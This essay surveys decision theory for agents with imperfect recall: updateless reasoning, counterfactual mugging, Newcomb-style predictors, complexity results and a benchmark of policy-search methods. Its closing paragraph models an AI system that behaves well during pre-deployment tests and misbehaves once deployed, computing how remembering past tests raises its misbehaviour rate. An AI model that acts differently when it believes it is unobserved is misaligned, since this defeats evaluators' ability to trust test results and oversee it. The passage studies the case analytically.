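The driver learns nothing by arriving at an exit, so he can easily reason as if he were still at the start. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, the agent learns how a coin landed before choosing. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent, who has never considered such a case before, has to decide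 whether to pay.

The policy of paying has an expected value of 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows that the coin has landed tails and that it will lose $100 and get nothing in return.

The answers of other decision theories depend on when someone asks the agent to commit itself. The LessWrong page imagines that the predictor makes a copy of the agent before tossing the coin and uses it for the prediction:

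| When the agent must decide | Causal | Evidential | Updateless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor copies it | pay | pay | pay |
| After the copying, before it sees the coin | refuse | pay | pay |
| After it sees tails | refuse | refuse | pay |

A causal decision theorist agrees to pay only while the agreement can still affect the copy. An evidential decision theorist agrees while heads is still possible, because agreeing is evidence that the copy would pay too. The table assumes that the agent is sure it is not the copy.

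The conflict can arise even though this agent forgets nothing and makes only one decision. The payoff after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, a point it never reaches if the coin lands heads. In ordinary decision trees, where every end point has a fixed payoff, an agent with perfect recall should never want to depart from its best plan partway through, but that result does not apply here.

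The case for judging from the start is weaker here than it was for the driver. Among two hundred agents who would pay, about a hundred receive $10,000 and the rest lose $100, so payers do well on average. But an agent that has seen tails knows which group it is in. A driver at an exit doesn't know whether exiting now would take him home or to the disastrous area, so as far as he can tell, all of his policy's possible results are still open. Justifying payment after tails requires the further premise that an agent should give weight to what it would have received in circumstances it knows did not arise.

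### Reasoning as a possible simulation

An agent might avoid this premise by doubting that it is the real agent. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine when such doubts lead a causal decision theorist to choose the policy that is best in advance. They begin with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969.

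An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box that is either empty or contains $1,000,000. It can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. Agents who take only the opaque box tend to get $1,000,000, while those who take both tend to get $1,000. Causal decision theory still recommends taking both, because the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and taking the transparent box as well adds $1,000 either way.

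But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, it should consider what its choice would cause in each case. As the simulation, it causes the predictor to fill the box by taking only one, which is worth $1,000,000. As the real agent, it loses $1,000. Taking one box therefore has an advantage of

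1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a small doubt is enough. Taking one box is better whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1/1001.

Suppose the predictor is right only 75% of the time. Evaluated in advance, taking one box is worth an expected $750,000 and taking both is worth $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty at random. After tails, it simulates the agent and follows the result. The agent decides once after heads and twice after tails, just as Sleeping Beauty wakes once or twice. Its credence that it is the simulation is 1/3 under thirding and 1/4 under halving.

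Both rules favour taking one box here, by about $332,667 and $249,250. They come apart if the transparent box holds $400,000. Taking one box is still better from the start, by $750,000 to $650,000. A thirder who counts only the present act agrees:

1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 ≈ $66,667.

A halver who counts only the present act does not:

1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000.

The agent in the counterfactual mugging can use the same reasoning. Suppose the predictor simulates the request for $100 only when the coin lands heads. An agent that hears the request is then equally likely to be the simulation after heads or the real agent after tails, so paying is worth $4,950 on average. Paying is no longer a certain loss, because the agent doesn't know that the coin landed tails.

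This argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money and the predictor has run something the agent could mistake for itself. A predictor might instead rely on a questionnaire. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction even then, because something sure to act exactly as the agent does may deserve the same treatment as an exact copy. Someone who thinks a written prediction has no point of view will not accept this.

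The probabilities are also less like ordinary beliefs than they appear. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor could run nine simulations and follow one of them at random. The agent's probability of being a simulation would rise from 1/2 to 9/10, but each simulation would have only a 1/9 chance of deciding what goes in the box. The advantage of taking one box would be 9/10 × 1/9 × $1,000,000 − 1/10 × $1,000 = $99,900. The recommendation and the predictor's accuracy would not change. Cooper and colleagues prove that the choice of simulation model never affects which policies pass, as long as the model reproduces how the prediction depends on the policy. An agent that knows only how accurate the predictor is can therefore find the right policy but has no reason to prefer one of these probabilities over another.

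### How the prediction may depend on the policy

A predictor, or another agent that reasons similarly, may respond to the agent's policy in complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues describe the response by a function that gives the other party's action probabilities for each policy the agent might follow. Their results depend on how smooth this function is:

| How the response depends on the policy | What simulations can reproduce |
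|---|---|
| A polynomial in the action probabilities, with no negative coefficients | The whole response, exactly |
| Continuous | The whole response, as closely as one likes, with enough simulations |
| Differentiable | The effect of any small change in the policy |

The first condition excludes some simple functions. Suppose the agent chooses A with probability p and the other party chooses it with probability 4p(1 − p). If p = 0, the other party never chooses A, so a predictor must not choose A when none of its simulations does. If p = 1/2, the other party is certain to choose A. But with any fixed number of simulations, there is a chance that none of them chooses A, so the predictor can't be certain to choose it.

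The last condition is enough for the local check, which considers only small departures from a policy. Cooper and colleagues use it to extend thirding to "Generalised Generalised Thirding", in which the agent weights each point where another party acts by how often that point comes up and how strongly the party responds to small changes in the agent's policy. With these beliefs, as with ordinary thirding, a policy passes the single-action check exactly when it meets the first-order conditions. The best policy therefore always passes, but poor ones can too.

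In one example, twin sisters have robbed a bank and each must decide whether to stay silent or testify against the other. Dorothea decides once, while Theodora decides twice, having forgotten the first time by the second, and counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 5 if only Theodora is silent, 0 if only Dorothea is silent, and 2 if neither is.

If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, she expects Theodora to do so on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. This is how Theodora would behave if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There are six simulations in all, so Dorothea gives herself a probability of 1/7 of being the real Dorothea. Three policies pass her check:

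| Probability that Dorothea stays silent | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is her best and the second is her worst. Simulation beliefs let her justify the best policy at a decision point, but to select it she still has to compare the policies' scores as calculated from the start.

If the response jumps, even the best policy can fail. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, a predictor poisons an agent's wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, and not drinking is worth 0. If the agent drinks with probability p, its expected payoff is −100p, so it should never drink.

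Suppose an agent that follows this policy checks whether its present action is best. If it is the real agent, the wine is good, because the predictor foresaw that it would not drink, and drinking just this once would gain it 1. If it is part of the prediction, drinking can cause the predictor to poison the wine, but this does no harm because the real agent won't drink it. So drinking looks better as long as the agent gives any probability to being real. Cooper and colleagues prove that this happens under any beliefs that meet two modest conditions. The beliefs must give some probability to being an exact copy of the agent that has a chance of existing, and none to situations that never arise under the policy.

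The jump causes the trouble. If the predictor instead ran one simulation and poisoned the wine whenever the simulation drank, the expected payoff would be p(1 − p) − 100p² = p − 101p². The best policy would be to drink with probability 1/202, and that policy would pass the check. An updateless agent can handle both predictors because it only needs to know the score of each policy.

The positive results also assume that every party randomises independently each time it acts. Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary too.

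### Which prior, and from what moment

An agent that never planned has no obvious moment from which to judge its policies. For the driver, any moment before the first exit works. He could even judge them from a time when he didn't know which road he would take, but each policy would then need a separate probability for each road he might recognise. What he does on one road doesn't affect his payoff on another, so the best probability to use on this road would still be 2/3.

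In counterfactual mugging, the best policy can depend on which earlier moment the agent judges from. Suppose the agent once thought it equally likely that the mugger existed or that a second predictor existed instead, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused the mugger. At that time, a policy of paying was worth 1/2 × $4,950 = $2,475 and a policy of refusing was worth 1/2 × $10,000 = $5,000. Paying became the better policy later, when the agent knew it had met the mugger but had not seen the coin. "Use your prior beliefs" could refer to either time, and it isn't clear what would make one the right choice.

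The choice of policy also depends on whether the score counts only what a commitment would cause. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor relies on the agent's genes. A commitment made after birth doesn't affect those genes, so a causal decision theorist would commit to taking both boxes. Causal reasoning would favor taking one box only if the agent imagined choosing its own genes before it was born. If the score also counts what a policy is evidence for, taking one box is better from either moment. Cooper and colleagues use this evidential scoring and, according to the LessWrong page, so does updateless decision theory.

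An updateless agent can learn from experience if its prior allows for the truth, which addresses the worry that it could be stuck with a bad prior. Suppose it meets the mugger many times and initially assigns a 1% probability to the coin having tails on both sides. If every toss lands tails, its best policy is to pay thirteen times, losing $1,300, and then refuse, because by then a trick coin is too likely for the possible reward to justify paying. An agent that updated on all the earlier tosses and ignored only the latest result would do the same. If the updateless agent assigned zero probability to a trick coin, it would keep paying forever, but an ordinary agent with that prior would never discover the trick either.

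The original driver seems unable to learn anything in this way, since he remembers nothing of earlier trips. This troubles people who think a decision problem makes sense only if the agent could have learned its rules. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has sketched an answer in which the driver makes the trip many times, always remembers whether he reached the right destination, and has a small probability ε of remembering each intersection.

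Kosoy considers a driver who usually remembers neither intersection but occasionally remembers one, and treats his situation as a version of Newcomb's problem. It is as if a predictor, by simulating him, had made his choice at every intersection he doesn't remember, while he chose for himself at any he does. She concludes that an agent using infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only partly, would learn the updateless policy. Its learning would be slower by a factor of about 1/ε, which is a thousand if the driver remembers one intersection in a thousand. Her sketch suggests how a driver could come to continue with probability 2/3 without planning in advance, but only if he is slightly less forgetful than the driver in the original problem.

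### Committing in advance when others do the same

Updateless reasoning can help an agent against opponents who predict its choices. In an example on the LessWrong page, Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. Once he has stolen, carrying out the threat would only add to her losses, so she lets it go if she follows causal decision theory. Bob can foresee this, so he steals. Suppose Alice loses 10 from a theft and another 50 from taking revenge, and Bob steals half the time if he expects no revenge. With a policy of letting it go, she loses 5 on average. With a policy of revenge, she loses less if the policy reduces the probability of theft below 1/12. An updateless Alice who expects that reduction will carry out her threat if Bob steals.

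If Bob is updateless too, he may have committed to stealing no matter what she threatens, expecting her to give up. In that case, Bob steals and she takes revenge, even though each chose the best policy by their own prior beliefs.

Dividing money is a more exact example of the problem. Two agents each demand either $3 or $7 out of $10 and get what they demand, unless both demand $7, in which case they get nothing. Demanding $7 is the better policy for an agent that thinks the other will demand $3 with probability above 3/7. If both think this probability is 1/2, they both demand $7 and get nothing.

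Either could avoid this by looking at the other's demand first and settling for $3 if necessary. An updateless agent can adopt that policy, since its actions can depend on anything it observes. But if others know that it will give way, they will demand $7 every time. Whether it should respond to what it learns therefore depends on what it expected of others beforehand, and agents with different expectations may commit to policies that clash. Maximising expected payoff from the start doesn't guarantee a good result against opponents who do the same. The driver doesn't face this problem because he has no opponent.

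### Uncertainty about mathematics

The predictor in the counterfactual mugging could replace the coin with a mathematical question, such as whether some distant digit of π is even. Suppose it asks for $100 if the digit is odd and would have paid $10,000 if the digit were even. In standard probability theory, an agent is certain of every mathematical truth from the start. If the digit is odd, the agent has always given that a probability of 1, so paying has an expected value of −$100. The agent will pay only if its prior beliefs leave mathematical facts uncertain in the right way.

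According to the LessWrong page, a full version of updateless decision theory requires a theory of beliefs about the results of unfinished calculations, and nobody has properly worked one out. The agent would need this theory even to think about itself, because it has to estimate what would follow from each possible action before it knows which one its own calculation will produce.

Abram Demski proposes a partial solution in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. He uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent first runs it briefly and uses the resulting rough probabilities to choose a policy for how to use the results of a much longer run. It then completes the longer run and follows the policy. If the digit of π is too hard to compute in the brief run, it still seems equally likely to be even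 or odd when the agent chooses its policy, so the agent chooses a policy of paying. It then pays even after learning from the longer run that the digit is odd.

The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent has more computing power than the predictor. With enough power, the agent can work out what the predictor has done and is then tempted to take both boxes. But if it chooses its policy early enough, the predictor can foresee the policy and respond to it, so the agent commits to taking one box.

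But Demski has no principled rule for how short the first run should be. The agent bases its policy on wild guesses about mathematics if the run is too short, and already knows the digit and refuses to pay if it is too long. Uncertainty about which moment to judge from therefore becomes uncertainty about how much calculation to ignore. Demski calls his method a "dirty trick" and admits that it gives little insight.

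Demski is also fairly sure that it fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and it sometimes tries an action at random to see what happens. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as one of these random trials. The agent could cross safely at any other time, but Demski sketches a proof by which it would convince itself that crossing is bad. After that, it would cross only in random trials. Choosing the policy earlier delays this result but doesn't prevent it.

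An agent that chooses its policy after a short run is also bound by that choice once it knows more. It can use its later knowledge to pick a better policy only if the early policy happens to include that step. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to replace its way of deciding, but he doubts that his approach will lead to one.

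## Weighing simplicity: assumptions, computation and memory

Judging policies from the start looks simpler than reasoning from a decision point you can't identify, which is part of Wei Dai's case for it. But a method that assumes very little may take impossibly long to run, and the policy it produces may be harder to carry out than a cruder one that does nearly as well.

### What each method has to assume

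To choose in advance, the driver needs the decision tree, its payoffs and the probabilities of any chance events. To check a policy from the road, he also needs a rule for location beliefs and a view of what his choice controls. If several policies pass the check, he needs a way to pick one. Each addition is another chance to go wrong. Only two of the six pairings of a belief rule with a view of control lead him to continue with probability 2/3, and the worst of the others lowers his expected payoff by about 0.15 per trip.

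Rarely reached decision points cause another problem. Suppose a driver comes to a ferry crossing on one trip in a thousand, and the wrong choice there lowers his payoff by 1. The loss is 1 when evaluated at the crossing, but the expected loss from the start is only 0.001. If his policy never takes him to the crossing, the expected loss from the start is zero, while evaluating the choice at the crossing requires beliefs about a situation his policy rules out. *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids the problem by measuring even single-action deviations by their effect on the payoff from the start.

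A conclusion that needs fewer premises is usually safer, but the shorter list for judging from the start covers only the inputs to the calculation. It leaves out the principle that an agent partway through should still do what was best at the beginning. An agent facing the counterfactual mugging can calculate the value of paying from equally few inputs, yet people disagree about whether it should pay once it has seen tails. The short list does have a modest benefit for the driver, since someone who can't decide between thirding and halving can still advise him to continue with probability 2/3.

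The local check can also require less knowledge of the decision tree. Suppose a passenger with a good memory notes what the driver did at each intersection and how the trip ended. Over 800 trips with a fair coin, the driver exits 600 times, with an average payoff of 1.33, and continues 600 times, with an average payoff of 2. The passenger can tell him to continue more often without knowing how many exits the road has. This is the single-action check with thirding, because each arrival at an intersection counts once. The passenger can't tell from the notes how much more often the driver should continue, but the driver can change his coin's bias slightly and the passenger can take a new set of notes.

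### Why the best policy can be hard to find

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists.

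A single agent with perfect recall can find its best policy quickly. Tewolde and colleagues show that with imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard. This holds for trees with one information set and at most three steps from start to finish, enough for one chance move and two decisions.

A small example shows how such a short problem can be so hard. A forgetful host must name a guest on two occasions, and on the second he can't remember whether he has already named one. He gets 1 if he names two different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. If he picks at random from a group of k guests who all know each other, his two choices differ with probability 1 − 1/k, which is also his expected payoff.

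No policy can beat the one that uses the largest such group. Suppose he sometimes names Ann and sometimes Bob, who don't know each other. He gains nothing by naming one of them and then the other, so his payoff changes linearly as he moves probability from one to the other. He can therefore move all of it to whichever is better without loss. He can repeat this until all the guests he might name know each other, and then he does best by naming them equally often.

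To find his best policy, the host must therefore find the largest group of mutual acquaintances at the party. He can do this by eye with five guests, but for large crowds the problem is NP-hard. The proof by Tewolde and colleagues uses a chance move to represent polynomials more generally, and relies on hardness results derived from this same problem of finding the largest group.

Forgetting can also make a problem hard without absent-mindedness. Suppose an agent must settle a guest list under many conditions, such as "Ann comes, or Bob stays away, or Cara comes". One condition is picked at random, and the agent answers separately about each of its three people, without knowing which condition it is or what it has already answered. The agent gets 1 if its answers meet the condition. It can guarantee 1 only if a single guest list meets every condition, and deciding whether such a list exists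 is another standard NP-hard problem.

Settling for an approximately optimal policy doesn't always make the problem easier. The agent in this example can get an average payoff of 7/8 by tossing a fair coin for every answer, because only one of the eight possible sets of answers breaks a given condition. But when payoffs run from 0 to 1, it is NP-hard in general to tell whether an agent can reach a target payoff or must fall short of it by at least a fixed amount, for any such amount below 1/8.

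These results describe how the computation needed grows in the worst case. The driver's problem stays manageable however many exits the road has, because he has only one probability to choose. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a method that runs in reasonable time on large trees as long as the total number of actions across the agent's information sets stays fixed. The host's problem becomes hard because each new guest adds an action.

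### Why a passing policy is easier to find

An agent that only wants a policy that passes the single-action check can start with any policy and keep making small improvements until none is left. Problems of this kind belong to a class called CLS, for "continuous local search". They always have a solution, but reaching it this way can take extremely long. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding a locally self-ratifying policy is as hard as any problem in CLS, even with one information set, no chance moves and at most five steps. They prove the same for trees without absent-mindedness that have at most six steps, so the difficulty doesn't depend on absent-mindedness.

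They also prove that the problem is no harder than CLS if it is easy to compute a minimum for how often the agent visits any information set it reaches. The driver's problem and versions of Sleeping Beauty meet this condition. The ferry crossing shows why the proof needs it, since a rounding error of 0.001 in the payoff from the start can become an error of 1 at a place the agent reaches once in a thousand trips. *Imperfect-Recall Games* removes the condition by measuring the gain from the start. A problem in CLS can't be NP-hard unless a widely held belief about NP is wrong, so finding a passing policy is probably easier than finding the best one.

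The difference is clearest when the agent doesn't need much precision. If each extra decimal place is allowed to multiply the running time by a fixed factor, the agent can find a policy that nearly passes the single-action check in reasonable time, but finding the best policy is still NP-hard. The shared-policy check with halving is between these in difficulty. At this level of precision, finding a policy that passes it is feasible if each information set has only a few actions, but probably not in general.

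However, finding a passing policy is easy because any passing policy will do. Finding one worth at least a given amount is NP-hard again, because the best policy always passes, so the agent would have to determine whether the best policy is worth that much.

Tewolde and colleagues ask in 2023 whether easier computation supports using the single-action criterion, at least for certain purposes, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* asks whether the criterion suits agents with limited computing power. Easier computation does support using the criterion to search for policies. It gives little support for using it as the standard of what makes a policy good, since an answer can be easy to find and still be poor. Calculating a given policy's payoff from the start takes one pass through the tree, even though finding the policy that maximises this payoff may be infeasible. An agent can therefore use the single-action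 criterion to search and the payoff from the start to compare the policies it finds.

### Tests on 61 problems

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues tested how well such searches work in practice. They built 61 problems, with trees ranging from 86 points to about 23 million. Some extend their earlier example of an AI system under test by letting the tester try several scenarios and the system act more than once after deployment. In others, the agent searches as in Battleship but forgets its misses. The rest have random trees, with payoffs between 0 and 1.

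One of their methods was Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for the best policy and proves that no other policy is better. The other seven only look for a policy that passes the single-action check. Three were versions of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. Four were versions of regret matching, which researchers had used mainly for games between two opponents, such as poker.

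In regret matching, the agent keeps a running score for each action, raising it when the action would have done better than the agent's current mixture and lowering it when the action would have done worse. It then chooses actions in proportion to their scores, ignoring negative ones. In a variant called RM+, scores never fall below zero. If the driver starts with a 0.5 probability of continuing and applies RM+ to the slopes of his expected payoff, that probability moves to 1, then to 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, so it is close to 2/3 after three updates. RM+ has no step size to choose, whereas gradient descent can be slow or unstable if the step size is wrong.

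Each local method ran from twelve random starting points on every problem, usually for at most four hours. The last column gives the share of problems on which a method matched the best value that any method found:

| Method | Finished | Matched the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
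| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive RM+ | 80.3% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished only on fairly small problems. On a testing problem with about 540,000 points, it had found a policy worth 6.41 when it ran out of time, while regret matching found one worth 8.54 in under twenty seconds.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats the usual methods, often by orders of magnitude. Their results support this conclusion for plain gradient descent. On one search problem with about 130,000 points, RM+, a version of regret matching, took two minutes, while gradient descent had not finished at the limit. The advantage over AMSGrad, a version of gradient descent that adapts its steps, is less clear. AMSGrad finished more often and was fastest on many of the large search problems, though it tended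 to settle on slightly worse policies. The comparison also favored AMSGrad, because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it on each problem and reported the best, while regret matching has no settings to tune.

The local methods often found very good policies. In the paper's main comparison, every local method shown matched Gurobi's value on the six testing and search problems that Gurobi finished. The local methods did worse on random trees. In one tree with about 35,000 points, Gurobi found a policy worth 1.00, the highest payoff possible, while the local methods stopped between 0.92 and 0.95. In another, Gurobi reached 0.69 and plain gradient descent only 0.55.

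Regret matching can also fail badly. Suppose an agent acts four times and gets 16 for choosing A, A, B, B in that order, and nothing otherwise. Its best policy is to toss a fair coin each time, for an expected payoff of 1. From any other starting mixture, regret matching jumps at once to always choosing A or always choosing B. It stays there because both policies pass the single-action check, even though they earn nothing. Gradient descent would find the fair coin from a nearby start.

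In another of the paper's examples, both families usually fail. If an agent chooses some action with probability x, its expected payoff is 10(x²⁰ − 0.1)². Always choosing the action is worth 8.1 and never choosing it is worth 0.1. The payoff falls until x reaches about 0.89 and then rises, so from about 89% of starting points both families end up with a payoff of 0.1. The benchmark results are therefore encouraging for similar problems, but they don't guarantee that either family will do well on a new one.

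### Opponents and missing equilibria

In the game between the driver and the policeman, no pair of policies is stable if the players can change their whole policies, because the driver's best reply switches between always exiting and never exiting as the policeman's probabilities change. The shared-policy check doesn't yield a stable pair either, because each player has only one information set, so changing the policy there means changing the whole policy.

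Single-action deviations don't cause such jumps, and Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has a set of policies that passes the single-action check for all players. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives a more direct version of the argument. It uses a rule that shifts each player's policy towards actions that do better than the player's current behaviour, with larger shifts for larger advantages. The rule is continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of policies unchanged. In that set, no action has an advantage. The proof by Lambert and colleagues depends on thirding beliefs, and they leave open whether such a solution always exists under other belief rules.

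The single-action check is also simpler in terms of computation. Finding a solution that passes it is about as hard as finding an ordinary equilibrium in a game where nobody forgets anything. Deciding whether a game between forgetful players has an ordinary equilibrium is harder, and would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve any NP problem in one step.

Lambert and colleagues value guaranteed existence because it lets a theorist make a prediction about any game. It is a weaker reason for a player to adopt a policy, since the guarantee doesn't make the policy a good one. A player can also get useful advice when no equilibrium exists. If the driver continues with probability 0.62, she escapes at least 38% of the time wherever the policeman waits. The policeman can limit her to at most 50% by choosing his place with a fair coin. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that when two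 players have opposed interests, an equilibrium exists exactly when their best guarantees are equal. Here they differ, but a cautious driver can still secure her 38% by planning in advance.

### Coins, notes and full memory

The policy itself can also be more or less simple to carry out. The driver with no opponent has these options:

| What he has | Policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never exit | 1 |
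| A fair coin | Toss it at each exit | 1.25 |
| The ideal coin | Continue two times in three | 1.33 |
| Full memory | Continue once, then exit | 4 |

A fair coin gives the absent-minded driver three quarters of what he can gain by randomising, so he has little reason to use an ideally biased one. Memory would help him far more than either coin, and it would also make the problem easier, because he could see what to do without algebra.

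Even a poor memory can be a better purchase than a good coin. Suppose that at the second exit, the driver remembers with probability m that he has passed the first. When he remembers, he exits and gets home. When he doesn't, he can't tell which exit he is at and continues with probability p. His expected payoff is

4p − 3(1 − m)p².

Without a coin, he should continue unless he remembers passing an exit, which is worth 1 + 3m. The best he can do with and without a coin is:

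| Chance of remembering (m) | Without a coin | With the best coin | Best p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.30 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| 20% | 1.60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 |

A driver whose memory works one time in nine does as well without a coin as a completely forgetful driver does with the best-weighted coin. If his memory works at least a third of the time, a coin doesn't improve his result.

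On a longer road, a little memory may achieve less. The driver who must leave at the seventeenth exit succeeds 2.2% of the time if he remembers nothing. Suppose he can remember only whether he has passed an even or odd number of exits, which takes one bit of memory. He needs to have passed sixteen, so he considers leaving only when the number is even. There are nine such occasions up to the seventeenth exit, and he does best to leave with probability 1/9 on each, which raises his chance of success to 4.3%. With more bits, he can remember the remainder after dividing the count by 4, 8 or 16:

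| Bits of memory | Chance of leaving at exit 17 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 8.2% |
| 3 | 14.8% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% |

He can do somewhat better than 25% by using four bits more cleverly, but he needs a fifth to count all the way. The fifth bit helps more than any of the first four, and if he can spare only one bit, he may reasonably choose to do without it.

Memory is useful only if the agent would act differently at points it now confuses. If the driver's home were at the end of the highway, remembering whether he had passed an exit would not help him. If the motel were worth 2 instead of 1, memory would still raise his payoff from 2 to 4, even though tossing a coin to decide whether to exit would no longer help.

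Designers sometimes choose a forgetful policy because it is easier to understand. A policy that depends only on the present situation, and not on how it arose, is shorter and easier to inspect. The 2026 paper by Tewolde and colleagues describes such policies as an extreme form of imperfect recall and notes that in some settings forgetful policies come close to the best. Forgetting can also free resources for something more useful. The first programs to beat top professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em planned with simplified models of the game. Their designers chose to drop details of earlier play that hardly mattered, which left room to represent the current hand more finely.

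Other agents forget because someone else needs them to, and the agent's own gain is then the wrong measure of memory's value. One example is the AI system that faces up to two tests before deployment and gains more by misbehaving once deployed. With no memory of earlier tests, its best policy has an expected payoff of 2.43, and it misbehaves after deployment on about 22% of runs. If it could count the tests it had passed, it would behave well until it had passed both, then misbehave because it would know it was no longer in a test. Its expected payoff would rise to 6.76, and it would misbehave after deployment on 64% of runs.
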